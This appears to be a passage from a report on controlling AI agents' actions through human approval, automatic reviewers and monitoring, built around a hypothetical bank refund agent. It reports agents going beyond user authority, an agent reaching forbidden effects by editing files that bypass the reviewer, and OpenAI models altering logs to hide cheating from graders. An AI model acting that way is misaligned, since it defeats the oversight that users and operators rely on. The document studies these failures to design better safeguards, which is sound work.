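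Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results while announcing that auto mode would become the default, so it had an interest in people doing badly. The sample is large enough that chance would move the 13.6% by only about two points either way. The artificial workspace is a bigger concern, because testers lost nothing by approving a destructive command in a practice project. Programmers with their own work at stake might read more carefully, or less carefully if they had a deadline. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the study can't show whether people improve after a mistake. Anthropic didn't report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked, and a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%. The study is good evidence that people who approve technical commands in the middle of other work miss most of the dangerous ones, but the rate could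 be quite different elsewhere.

Anthropic's data on ordinary use point the same way, though less conclusively. Users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate could be appropriate, since Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. However, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Many of those rejections may be about design preferences rather than safety, but users are evidently reading the plans.

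Anthropic also compared sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each one for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. It found such harm in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, though, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

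### An experiment in which people did better

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports much better results from a smaller study. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Its instructions required 11, and the other 7 were what Yan calls overreach, actions beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

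One group of 34 people allowed or denied every action. They approved 94% of the required actions and 40.3% of the overreach. Much of the overreach they approved was a single action, a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 30 of the 34 allowed and many people might welcome. Without that call, they approved 32% of the overreach.

| | Anthropic's testers | Yan's per-action group |
|---|---|---|
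| People | 1,053 professional testers | 34 people from outside the software industry |
| Setting | A coding session | Supervising the assistant, with no other work to do |
| Bad actions | One per session, sometimes after more than 50 harmless prompts | 7 out of 18 |
| Wording | Computer commands | Plain descriptions that included the data, recipient or amount |
| Bad actions stopped | 13.6% | About 60% |

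Yan's participants may have stopped more bad actions because they met them often, could understand the descriptions or had nothing else to do. Their shorter session probably explains little, because Anthropic's testers stopped only 17% even near the start. The severity of the actions should have favoured the testers, since a clearly dangerous command ought to be easier to refuse than $12 of travel insurance. But the studies differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered.

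One of Yan's comparisons casts some doubt on frequency as the explanation. For a second group of 44 people, a model automatically allowed 8 of the required actions and left the other 10 actions, including all the overreach, for people to review. Of those 10 prompts, 7 were bad, compared with 7 of 18 for the first group, yet people approved slightly more of the overreach (46.1%). That difference may be chance, but filtering out harmless prompts did not visibly make people more careful.

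Before the day began, the remaining 35 participants set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. This group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the people who judged every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1 points), although standing rules might be expected to hold up better than a tired person's judgment.

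The rules failed mainly because they sent most decisions back to people as prompts. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and they approved two-thirds of the overreach in the resulting prompts. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133. The 16 "never" rules stopped 31 overreach actions without any prompt but also blocked 11 required actions.

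Participants sometimes approved actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take. They did so in 24 of the 56 cases in which they had chosen "ask" for such an action's category and later received a prompt about the action.

Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, including the group that blocked least. A bank therefore can't rely on how reviewers feel about its approval process to judge whether it works.

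Yan's simulation took about eleven minutes and put no real money or data at risk. Yan also recruited part of the rule-writing group later, without random assignment. Among the randomly assigned participants, the gap was 25.0 points, but only 16 of them wrote rules. The study doesn't establish why people with rules approved more when a prompt arrived.

### Why rare dangers are easy to miss

Psychologists have found that people searching for something are more likely to miss it when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had in mind searches such as looking for knives in luggage or tumours in mammograms. When they reduced the share of images that contained a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. People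 can miss an even larger share when targets are rarer still. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why people miss rare targets. Someone who seldom finds anything may examine less of each image before giving up. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses to drifting attention.

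If 0.1% of the bank agent's actions are harmful, a person who reviews all 2,000 each day would see two harmful ones, a lower rate than in most of these experiments. The experiments' percentages probably don't carry over, because judging whether a customer deserves a refund is very different from finding a knife in an X-ray image. But the same conditions are present, and the bank's reviewer has the further disadvantage that she rarely learns about her mistakes. Someone who approved the first hotel refund on day 3 would have heard nothing until day 23, and might have approved 199 more by then.

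Code reviewers also seem to become less careful over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked how often people approved changes written by AI agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five points, 65% came to approve more and 35% less. The effort reviewers put into comments suggested that the increases came more from habit than from well-founded trust in the agents' work.

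### From too many prompts to none

People who receive too many prompts may turn them off. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off. By June 2026, 5% of active command-line users had written a rule that allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad in practice. Wang and colleagues point out that every click on "always allow" quietly expands an agent's permissions, and that current products have no systematic way to narrow them.

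*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of the 290. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, including some of the same reports, the approval prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the file contains. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm could not be fully undone.

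These reports show how a strict approval process can end with users switching off prompts altogether. Zhong and colleagues explain that users accept the risk because the alternative is to answer hundreds of prompts per session. The reports can't show how often switching off prompts leads to harm, because nobody publishes a report when nothing goes wrong. Failures in the agents' software also contributed to more reports (218) than users did.

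The bank can't stop its reviewers from approving everything, even if it prevents them from switching off the gate. A manager with a backlog can also raise the threshold for human approval from $500 to $2,000 and call it an efficiency measure.

### What happened when a company doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per developer roughly doubled, and the total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice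 as much to review.

The company reached its target largely by letting more pull requests skip human review. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. The queue also slowed the work, as pull requests written with AI took about 20% longer than comparable ones to get from first human review to completion.

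It is less clear that this did any damage. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden fall in quality. Perhaps much of the lost review was unnecessary. But they warn that the measure misses defects, incidents and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain, and they studied only one company.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) similarly found that contributors to open-source projects closed most of their AI-assisted pull requests without any explicit review. Automatic review doesn't seem to remove the pressure on people. The results in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) don't support the claim that it does, and its interviews suggest that a growing volume of work may be why teams adopt automatic review.

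### How much one reviewer can read

Suppose the bank's reviewer needs three minutes per action to read a short conversation and check the account. Reviewing all 2,000 daily actions would take 100 hours, or 20 people reading for five hours each. The agent's 90 refunds and 10 closures make up 5% of its actions. If the gate sent only those to people, one reviewer could read them all in five hours, leaving address changes and balance answers to automatic checks.

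Those totals depend on reviewers spending three minutes on each action. Yan's participants spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or about eight seconds each. At that speed, one person could approve all 2,000 actions in under four and a half hours. The bank's records would show that a human had approved every action, even though nobody had read the conversations.

Sending fewer actions to people helps only if the harmful ones are among them. The share of harmful actions that human review stops is

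share sent to a person × share that the person stops

If the gate sends the reviewer 80% of the harmful actions and the reviewer stops 60% of those, human review stops 48% of all harmful actions. A reviewer who sees every action and stops 13.6% of the harmful ones does much worse and has twenty times as many actions to read. At these rates, selective review is better if the gate sends at least 23% of the harmful actions. But the 60% and the 13.6% come from two very different experiments, and there is no proof that a lighter load would raise the bank's reviewer from 13.6% to 60%. Anthropic also advises selective review, still recommending that people themselves review high-stakes changes to live systems.

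The bank needs spare capacity too, because requests don't arrive evenly. In the simplest queueing model, with one reviewer, random arrivals and reviews of varying length, the average wait before a review begins is

*t* × *u*/(1 − *u*)

where *t* is the average length of a review and *u* is the share of the day that the reviewer is busy. With three-minute reviews and an eight-hour day, this gives:

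| Requests a day | Share of the day busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62.5% | 5 minutes |
| 144 | 90% | 27 minutes |
| 152 | 95% | 57 minutes |

When requests rise by about half, customers wait eleven times as long. The reviewer can cut the wait from 57 minutes to under two by halving her reading time. Customers and managers notice the shorter wait immediately, but the bank may take weeks to discover the extra mistakes she makes by hurrying. Reid and colleagues describe the same danger in multi-agent systems, where demands on human oversight can outgrow people's ability to intervene.

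### Which remedies researchers have tested

The most obvious remedy is to limit each reviewer's load, though none of these studies tested such a limit. The decline among Anthropic's testers suggests that a limit below 50 prompts would help, but even the fresh testers stopped only about 17%. *Habituation at the Gate* recommends rotating reviewers and taking a second look at long runs of approvals by one person, while He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for the depth of review and to decide in advance which changes may skip it. These suggestions are reasonable but also untested. If the bank sets a limit, it should decide beforehand how to handle requests above it, so that nobody has to decide under pressure.

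Planted errors have much better experimental support, although it comes from a different task. At many airports, software inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, then immediately after the screener responds, tells them it was a test. Screeners whose scores fall too low may have to retrain. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method on 102 students who searched for a letter T among shapes resembling an L. A T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary trials. When the researchers added 50 trials that each contained a T, and showed students where it was after each answer, the students missed fewer targets in the ordinary trials and false alarms remained rare.

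In a second experiment, students looked for two letters, and the benefit for each depended on how often that letter appeared in the added trials. So if the bank plants fake requests in which impostors try to close accounts, its reviewers will probably get better at spotting impostors but not hotel holds.

Other attempts to reduce the effect have been disappointing. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier team tried seven remedies, and the only one that helped was adding bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also raised false alarms. Forcing people to wait before answering did not remove the effect. Becker and colleagues note that experiments with two searchers have given mixed results.

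Following their ratio of one planted case to five real ones, the bank would add 20 planted requests to the 100 its reviewer checks each day, which would take her another hour. Even if this didn't make her more alert, the bank could measure how often she catches planted errors. It can't otherwise know her catch rate because nobody has a list of the harmful actions she approved. After five days and 100 planted errors, the bank would know the rate for errors of that kind to within about ten percentage points. The gate must block every planted request, even if the reviewer approves it.

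Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, which gives some indirect support for reviewing plans instead of single actions. But that figure measures how often people object, and they may still overlook the dangerous step in a plan. At the bank, this would mean having a person review each new instruction before the agent follows it. The faulty refund instruction would have required one decision instead of 200, and the reviewer could have spent an hour asking which businesses might show the same charge twice. The gate would still have to keep the agent within the approved plan.

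Zhong and colleagues built and tested a related idea, a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user reviews them together at the end. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) and interrupted the user less. On 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage themselves in 8, and the changes in the other 3 were still waiting for the user to accept or reject. Fewer interruptions may leave the user more attention for the final review, but these tests do not show this. The method suits files better than payments, because a customer will notice if a refund is held until the evening.

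The evidence for clearer prompts is weaker. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) proposes that prompts should show whether the user can recover from an action. Hossain and colleagues tested a screen that arranges the facts around an action's consequences, but their trial was too small to show that the screen prevents bad approvals.

For the hotel refunds, which facts the prompt shows would matter more than how it arranges them. "Refund $180, duplicate charge, customer verified" gives a reviewer no reason to refuse. If the prompt added that the first line was a hold from check-in, she would probably refuse within seconds. But a bank that knew to display that fact could write a rule to block the refund without asking her. She is more useful for requests where nobody knows in advance which fact will matter, and she needs the full three minutes or longer for those.

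## Too much automation: how automatic checks fail

The bank could replace its human reviewers, who approve most dangerous requests when tired, with an automatic reviewer that doesn't tire and costs far less per action. This reviewer can still fail in four ways. It can misjudge an action, or lack the one fact that makes the action harmful. The action can also take a route that bypasses the reviewer, and people may stop checking because they assume the reviewer already has. A better model would help mainly with the misjudgements.

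### Recognising the danger and allowing it anyway

When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, it published error rates for the two-stage reviewer. On 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, the false-alarm rate was 0.4%. On 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the miss rate was 17%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented to the action. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a pull request has not agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history, but the reviewer may treat the request as permission. Every rewording of the reviewer's instructions that Anthropic tried did more harm than good.

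The bank's reviewer could easily make the same mistake. A customer who writes "I'm done with the savings account, please sort it out" may want to move the balance, stop a monthly transfer or close the account. If the agent proposes closing it, the reviewer may know that closures are serious and still allow this one because the message looks enough like a request to close the account.

The bank can reduce such misses by accepting more false alarms. Anthropic's quick first stage missed 6.6% of the 52 actions but would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. The second stage, which rechecks the blocked actions, cut false alarms to 0.4% but let through some actions that the first stage had rightly stopped.

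The bank can make different choices for different actions. If these rates held for its 90 daily refunds, the strict first stage would wrongly flag about eight a day. A person could read those in under half an hour, so the bank could send them to her instead of to a second model. The 1,700 daily balance answers would produce about 145 false alarms, so the second stage makes more sense there.

### Actions that never reach the reviewer

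*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, consists of 128 requests to delete old branches of code, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. The user's general aim is clear, but the items she may change are next to similar ones that she may not. The researchers fixed in advance which items each request covered.

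The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond the user's authority. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142, a miss rate of 81% (95% confidence interval 74% to 87%).

Of those 115 actions, 51 were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without review because programmers can usually reverse them. But in these tests, some project files held the working record of what was in storage, so editing those files had the same effect as deleting the stored items. When the agent couldn't find the usual command, it used another tool it had, and it wasn't trying to evade the reviewer.

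A better reviewer would not have stopped any of those 51 edits. The bank could create a similar gap. Suppose its payment system pays every refund listed in a nightly file, and an engineer lets the agent edit that file to correct customers' names. The agent could then change a payment without proposing one, so the change would not pass through the gate. The bank should list every route by which money, addresses or accounts can change, and check that each one passes through the gate.

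The bypass explains only part of the result. The reviewer missed 64 of the 91 harmful actions it examined (70%) and blocked 22 of the 69 harmless ones (32%). Ji and colleagues suspect that it judged actions by how many items they affected, without checking whether the user had authorised each item. It allowed precise commands aimed at a single wrong item more often than commands that affected many items, although the mix of tasks explains some of that difference.

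### The same command, harmless and harmful

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard clean-up command that deletes only replaceable files in one project but deletes the source code and its history in another. The difference is in a project file that the command uses, so a reviewer that reads only the command cannot tell the two cases apart. In another example, a user asks for a routine database update, and the program that carries it out also deletes three tables.

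The researchers built 102 tasks with hidden damage of this kind, each paired with a harmless version that used the same request and command. A model that reviewed the commands with the whole conversation in view could not reliably tell the two groups apart. It blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm.

Wu and colleagues then ran each command in an isolated workspace before the model allowed or blocked it. They gave the model a short report of what had changed, and restored the workspace if the model blocked the command. Harm fell to 7.8% and false blocks to 1.0%. The method works only for effects that stay inside the workspace, because nobody can take back a payment or an email once it has been sent.

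More text doesn't necessarily help a reviewer. Anthropic found that its reviewer did worse on the overeager actions when it could also read the agent's messages and tool results. In Wu's experiment, a specific fact about the command's effect did help. In the hotel case, the missing fact is whether the first line on the account is a hold, and a more capable model reading the same conversation would still lack it. For closures, the bank could test the closure on a copy of the account and give the reviewer a list of the payments that would fail in the next month.

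### When everyone stops looking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine proposes without checking it adequately. Suppose the bank's automatic reviewer misses 10% of wrongful closures, and a clerk who reads the conversations misses 40%. If their misses are independent, 4% of wrongful closures get past both.

Now suppose the clerk's screen shows "automatic check passed" beside each closure. The message is nearly always right, so she has less reason to read closely each month, and eventually she misses 95% of errors. The two checks together now miss 9.5%, although the automatic reviewer is as good as it was. If an update then raises the reviewer's miss rate to 50%, the combined rate rises to 47.5%, compared with 20% if the clerk had stayed attentive.

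Telling the clerk to be careful probably won't change this for long, because almost every day she loses nothing by trusting the message. The bank could hide the automatic verdict until she has recorded her own. It could also track how often she disagrees with the reviewer, since a clerk who never disagrees may have stopped reading.

Many people already rely on automatic review. Claude Code now starts interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), and the software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic staff as saying that almost everyone at the company uses it. This doesn't prove that people have become careless, but if they inspect finished work less because an automatic reviewer has approved each step, an error rate measured on single actions won't detect the change.

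### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a severe example of an organisation removing human checks from high-impact decisions. It used simple automation and no AI. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme called the automation "a system of business rules" and "extremely rigid" (quoted in iTnews, *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*).

The Department of Human Services compared welfare recipients' reported income with their tax records. Before the scheme, staff investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches a year. Under the scheme, the department planned to handle most cases entirely online and to reduce or eliminate its staff's work, according to the extract from the Royal Commission's report that Self-Employed Australia reproduces.

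Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax records covered longer periods. If the department had no better information, the program spread the recorded income evenly across the fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and received benefits for the second half, when she earned nothing. Averaging gives her A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she seems to have hidden income while claiming benefits, and the program calculates a debt she doesn't owe.

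A case officer who phoned the recipient's employer would have found the mistake. Parliament of Australia's *Data matching* reports that staff had made manual checks before the scheme. It also records a legal centre's complaint that recipients now had to find details of their fortnightly pay from years earlier. According to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Australia’s Robodebt scheme*, recipients had to disprove the alleged overpayments and had less access to case officers if they wanted to dispute them. The department had therefore weakened the check before each debt and made it harder for recipients to raise disputes that might have exposed the fault.

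*Accountability and justice*, an Australian Senate committee report, estimates that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The department stopped raising debts from averaging alone in November 2019, more than three years after the full launch. In 2020 the government reduced the debts based on averaging to zero, according to *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's banking supervisor. The Royal Commission found that the scheme was inaccurate and did not comply with the law on calculating income. It wrote that the automation, "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did" (quoted in CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*).

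Official misconduct was also a factor. An anti-corruption investigation later found serious corrupt conduct by two officials, one of whom had intentionally misled another department while a Cabinet submission was being prepared in 2015, as Information Age's *commission finds serious corrupt conduct in robodebt rollout* reports. A clerk approving each notice might have had no power to challenge a method that senior officials wanted. The director of an Adelaide research centre argued in the Centre for Augmented Reasoning's *ROBODEBT NEEDED MORE AI, NOT LESS* (2023) that people had made the bad decisions and automation had magnified their effect.

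The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that automated decisions come with a clear way to seek review, a plain explanation of how the process works, and rules that independent experts can examine. It also suggested having a public body audit such systems, but it did not ask for a person to approve every decision. For the bank, a clear way to seek review would mean that a customer whose account the agent has closed can reach someone with the power to reopen it.

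### Miss rates that cannot be ranked

Anthropic reported two further tests in its August announcement about auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the stronger reviewer caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

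| Test | Harmful actions | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary use | None | Not measured | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, real overeager actions | 52 actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later | 17% | Not measured |
| Anthropic, synthetic data leaks | 1,000 generated attempts to send data outside | 5.7% | Not measured |
| Apollo Research, after strengthening | Synthetic attacks in coding sessions | 7% | Not reported |
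| AmPermBench, all actions | 142 actions in ambiguous tasks | 81% | 20% |
| AmPermBench, actions the reviewer examined | 91 of those 142 | 70% | 32% |

A reviewer's miss rate depends partly on the mix of blatant and borderline cases in the test, so this table does not show that the reviewer became ten times better between AmPermBench and Apollo's tests. Suppose a reviewer misses 5% of blatant cases and 80% of borderline ones. It would miss 12.5% of cases in a test where nine-tenths are blatant, and 72.5% in a test where nine-tenths are borderline. Ji and colleagues chose borderline cases on purpose, and they warn against comparing their result with Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic says that Apollo's 7% is not an estimate for real traffic.

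The reviewer also changed between tests. Ji and colleagues ran theirs in April, before Anthropic gave the reviewer more information about the code it was protecting.

Even the 17%, which comes from real work, is uncertain. With only 52 cases, the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The set also contains only actions that somebody noticed. If the most dangerous actions are the ones that both people and software overlook, they are missing from the test.

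A very low figure can also mislead. In another test, by a company called Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack an agent succeeded against the Claude models running in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode. The models themselves resisted almost every attempt, so the result is weak evidence of how well the reviewer works.

### Shared blind spots

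The bank's agent and its automatic reviewer may both be language models, and perhaps even the same one. Suppose the agent fails to recognise 10% of fraudulent closure requests, and the reviewer, tested on the same requests, also fails on 10%. It is tempting to multiply the rates and conclude that only 1% of the requests would get past both. That is right only if the failures are independent. The general rule is

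share that both miss = share the agent misses × share of those that the reviewer also misses

Out of 1,000 fraudulent requests, the agent misses 100. If the reviewer catches 90 of these, 10 get through. But if the same wording fools both models, all 100 could get through. The reviewer would then add no protection against this fraud, even though it catches 90% of cases when the bank tests it separately.

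Between these extremes, the share of requests that both checks miss is 1% + 9% × *c*, where *c* is the correlation between their failures (0 if they fail independently, 1 if they fail on exactly the same requests). A correlation of 0.3 raises the share from 1% to 3.7%.

There is little evidence on how large this overlap is for real agents. In AmPermBench, the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same model that Anthropic reported using for the reviewer. A shared blind spot could explain the 70% miss rate, but the cases may have been hard for any reviewer. Ji and colleagues did not test which explanation was correct.

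An agent that reviews its own work is an extreme case. Wu and colleagues also tested the file system from the previous section, which shows an agent its changes and lets it undo them. The agent undid changes in 66 of the 102 dangerous runs. Of the 36 runs where it undid nothing, 33 ended in harm. An independent model that judged the effects before the changes became permanent did much better, though the timing may explain part of its advantage.

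For its own estimate, the bank should test the reviewer on real mistakes made by its agent. Anthropic's 17% includes some of the overlap because Claude had proposed all 52 actions, but the 5.7% on generated attempts may not include any. If the bank replaces either model, it has to measure the overlap again.

A second check helps most when it fails for different reasons than the first. A $500 limit that relies on the bank's records does not depend on how either model reads the customer's message. A reviewer model from another supplier may also help, but models trained on similar text could still misunderstand the same request.

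### Compared with tired people

An automatic reviewer with all these weaknesses can still be better than the person it replaces. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Auto mode also stopped an agent at Anthropic late in a long session. The agent had tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress.

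Anthropic's data on flagged sessions from ordinary use are harder to interpret. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and the ranking could reverse if they were shares of all sessions. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would appear in 63 of the flagged manual sessions (6.3%) and 72 of the flagged auto mode sessions (2.4%), so auto mode would have the higher share of all sessions. The two shares would be equal if auto mode sessions were about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged.

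Anthropic does not report how often each kind of session was flagged. The rate for auto mode could be higher if the safety systems also flag dangerous attempts that the reviewer then blocks, because those sessions would add to the count without adding any harm. It could also be higher because people may give auto mode longer and riskier tasks. The sample included only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and neither group includes harm that the safety systems missed.

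If the model that graded the harm has the same blind spots as the automatic reviewer, it will miss some of the harm the reviewer allowed, which would make auto mode look safer than it is. The comparison is therefore modest evidence for automatic review. The controlled study is stronger evidence, at least for blatant commands in the middle of other work.

Neither result shows that auto mode does better than a person who carefully reads a few important requests. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all prompts, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action. The bank's ten daily closures are few enough for a person to review each one carefully. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

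## During operation: logs, alarms and the delay before discovery

If a harmful action gets past the tests, the gate and the reviewers, the bank can only discover it afterwards, from records of what the agent did. To catch it this way, the bank has to record the relevant fact, calculate a measure from it, compare that measure with a threshold, send an alarm to someone, and give that person the power to intervene. If any step fails, the others are useless. In the hotel case, the first step fails if the payment records leave out the type of business, and the last fails if the refunds manager has to wait for a committee before she can withdraw an instruction.

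### What to record

For every step an agent takes, Zabolotnii would log the time, the decision and the reason for it, the result of each check, and the reviewer and her verdict. He would also log the versions of the rules and components in force. In the hotel refund case, the versions would have been the most useful part of the log. If the log records the instruction version used for each refund, an engineer can in a minute list every refund made under the faulty version. Otherwise someone has to go through all 2,070 refunds since day 0.

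Zabolotnii also treats a missing record as a failure in operation rather than paperwork to complete later. A payment with no matching entry from the gate should therefore raise an alarm immediately, because the money probably left by a route nobody is checking.

The agent must not be able to change these records. OpenAI found that some of its models tried to erase or alter their own outputs and message logs to hide cheating from automatic graders. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors used.

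### Performance, behaviour and the controls themselves

Monitoring performance means measuring how often the agent gets things right, while monitoring behaviour means tracking what it does, even before anyone knows whether it was right. The bank also has to monitor its controls, since a gate or a reviewer can stop working without any visible change in the agent.

| Signal | What it monitors | Speed needed | Who receives it | What they may stop |
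|---|---|---|---|---|
| A payment with no entry from the gate | Controls | Seconds | A program, then the engineer on call | All refunds |
| Refunds under one new instruction pass $3,600 | Behaviour | Seconds | A program | That instruction |
| The agent tries to reach a system it doesn't need | Behaviour | Minutes | The security team | The agent |
| The oldest approval request has waited 30 minutes | Controls | Minutes | The shift manager | New closure requests |
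| Refunds by type of business | Behaviour | A day | The refunds manager | Any refund instruction |
| Wrong refunds found on a later recheck | Performance | A day | The refunds manager | Any refund instruction |
| Share of requests each reviewer refuses | Controls | A week | The head of customer service | A reviewer's shift |
| Balance questions that customers ask twice | Performance | A week | The agent's owner | Nothing, but she can order a repair |

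How fast the bank needs to act depends on how much harm accumulates while it waits. The hotel fault cost $1,800 a day, so a daily count was fast enough to keep the loss small. An agent stuck in a loop that pays a $500 refund every second would pay out $450,000 in the 15 minutes an engineer might need to wake up and log in. For that kind of fault, a program has to stop the payments before alerting a person.

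The Federal Reserve and its partners let the frequency and scope of monitoring reports depend on the model's nature and materiality and on the availability of new data. The same reasoning works for an agent's individual actions.

Signals about controls are the hardest to interpret. If reviewers used to refuse 5% of requests and now refuse 1%, the agent may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped reading. If the number of blocked actions falls to zero, the gate may be broken. The bank can find out by testing the control directly, for example by sending the gate a fake refund every hour and checking that the gate blocks it. OpenAI is adding similar automated tests to its research systems, along with decoys that raise an alarm if an agent touches them.

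### A cumulative-sum chart of refund errors

Some refunds are wrong even when nothing has changed, so the bank has to distinguish a new fault from chance. Suppose a program rechecks each account seven days after a refund. If one of the two charges has disappeared, it was only a hold and the refund was a mistake. The program normally finds one mistake a day on average, and the bank wants to know if the average rises to three.

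The simplest control chart would raise an alarm on any day with five or more mistakes. A cumulative-sum chart adds up the excess over several days instead. The bank chooses a reference value between the normal rate and the faulty one. A standard formula, (3 − 1)/ln 3, gives 1.8, which the bank can round to 2. Each day's sum is then

*S* = the larger of 0 and (yesterday's *S* + today's mistakes − 2)

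The chart raises an alarm when *S* reaches 4. In this example, a fault begins to show on day 4.

| Day | Mistakes found | Yesterday's sum + mistakes − 2 | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 + 1 − 2 = −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 + 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 + 0 − 2 = −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 + 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 + 2 − 2 = 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 + 4 − 2 = 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 + 3 − 2 = 4 | 4, alarm |

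No single day had five mistakes, so the simpler chart would not have raised an alarm. Resetting negative sums to zero also matters, because otherwise a good month would push the sum below zero and a new fault would go unnoticed until its mistakes had offset that.

The bank can make the alarm faster by lowering the level, at the price of more false alarms. If mistakes are independent and follow the usual distribution for rare events (the Poisson distribution), the averages are:

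| Rule | Time between false alarms | Time to notice a rise from one to three a day |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative sum reaches 3 | 5 months | 3.4 days |
| Cumulative sum reaches 4 | 18 months | 4.4 days |
| Cumulative sum reaches 5 | 5 years | 5.4 days |
| Five mistakes in one day | 9 months | 5.4 days |

The bottom two rules detect the fault equally fast, but the single-day rule gives seven times as many false alarms. If the bank had 50 such charts, each giving a false alarm every 18 months, it would get one about every 11 days.

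The seven-day wait before the recheck adds more delay than any choice of alarm level. The hotel fault was so large that the chart would have raised an alarm on its first day of data, but that day would have been day 10, after 70 wrong refunds worth $12,600. A count of refunds by type of business could have raised the alarm on day 5, after 20 wrong refunds. The count is less reliable evidence of a fault, because hotel refunds also rise in the holiday season. It makes sense to run both and let the count pause an instruction while somebody investigates.

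A chart can also miss a fault that was already present when its baseline was measured. If the hotel fault had been present while the bank was measuring the normal rate, that rate would have included ten wrong refunds a day.

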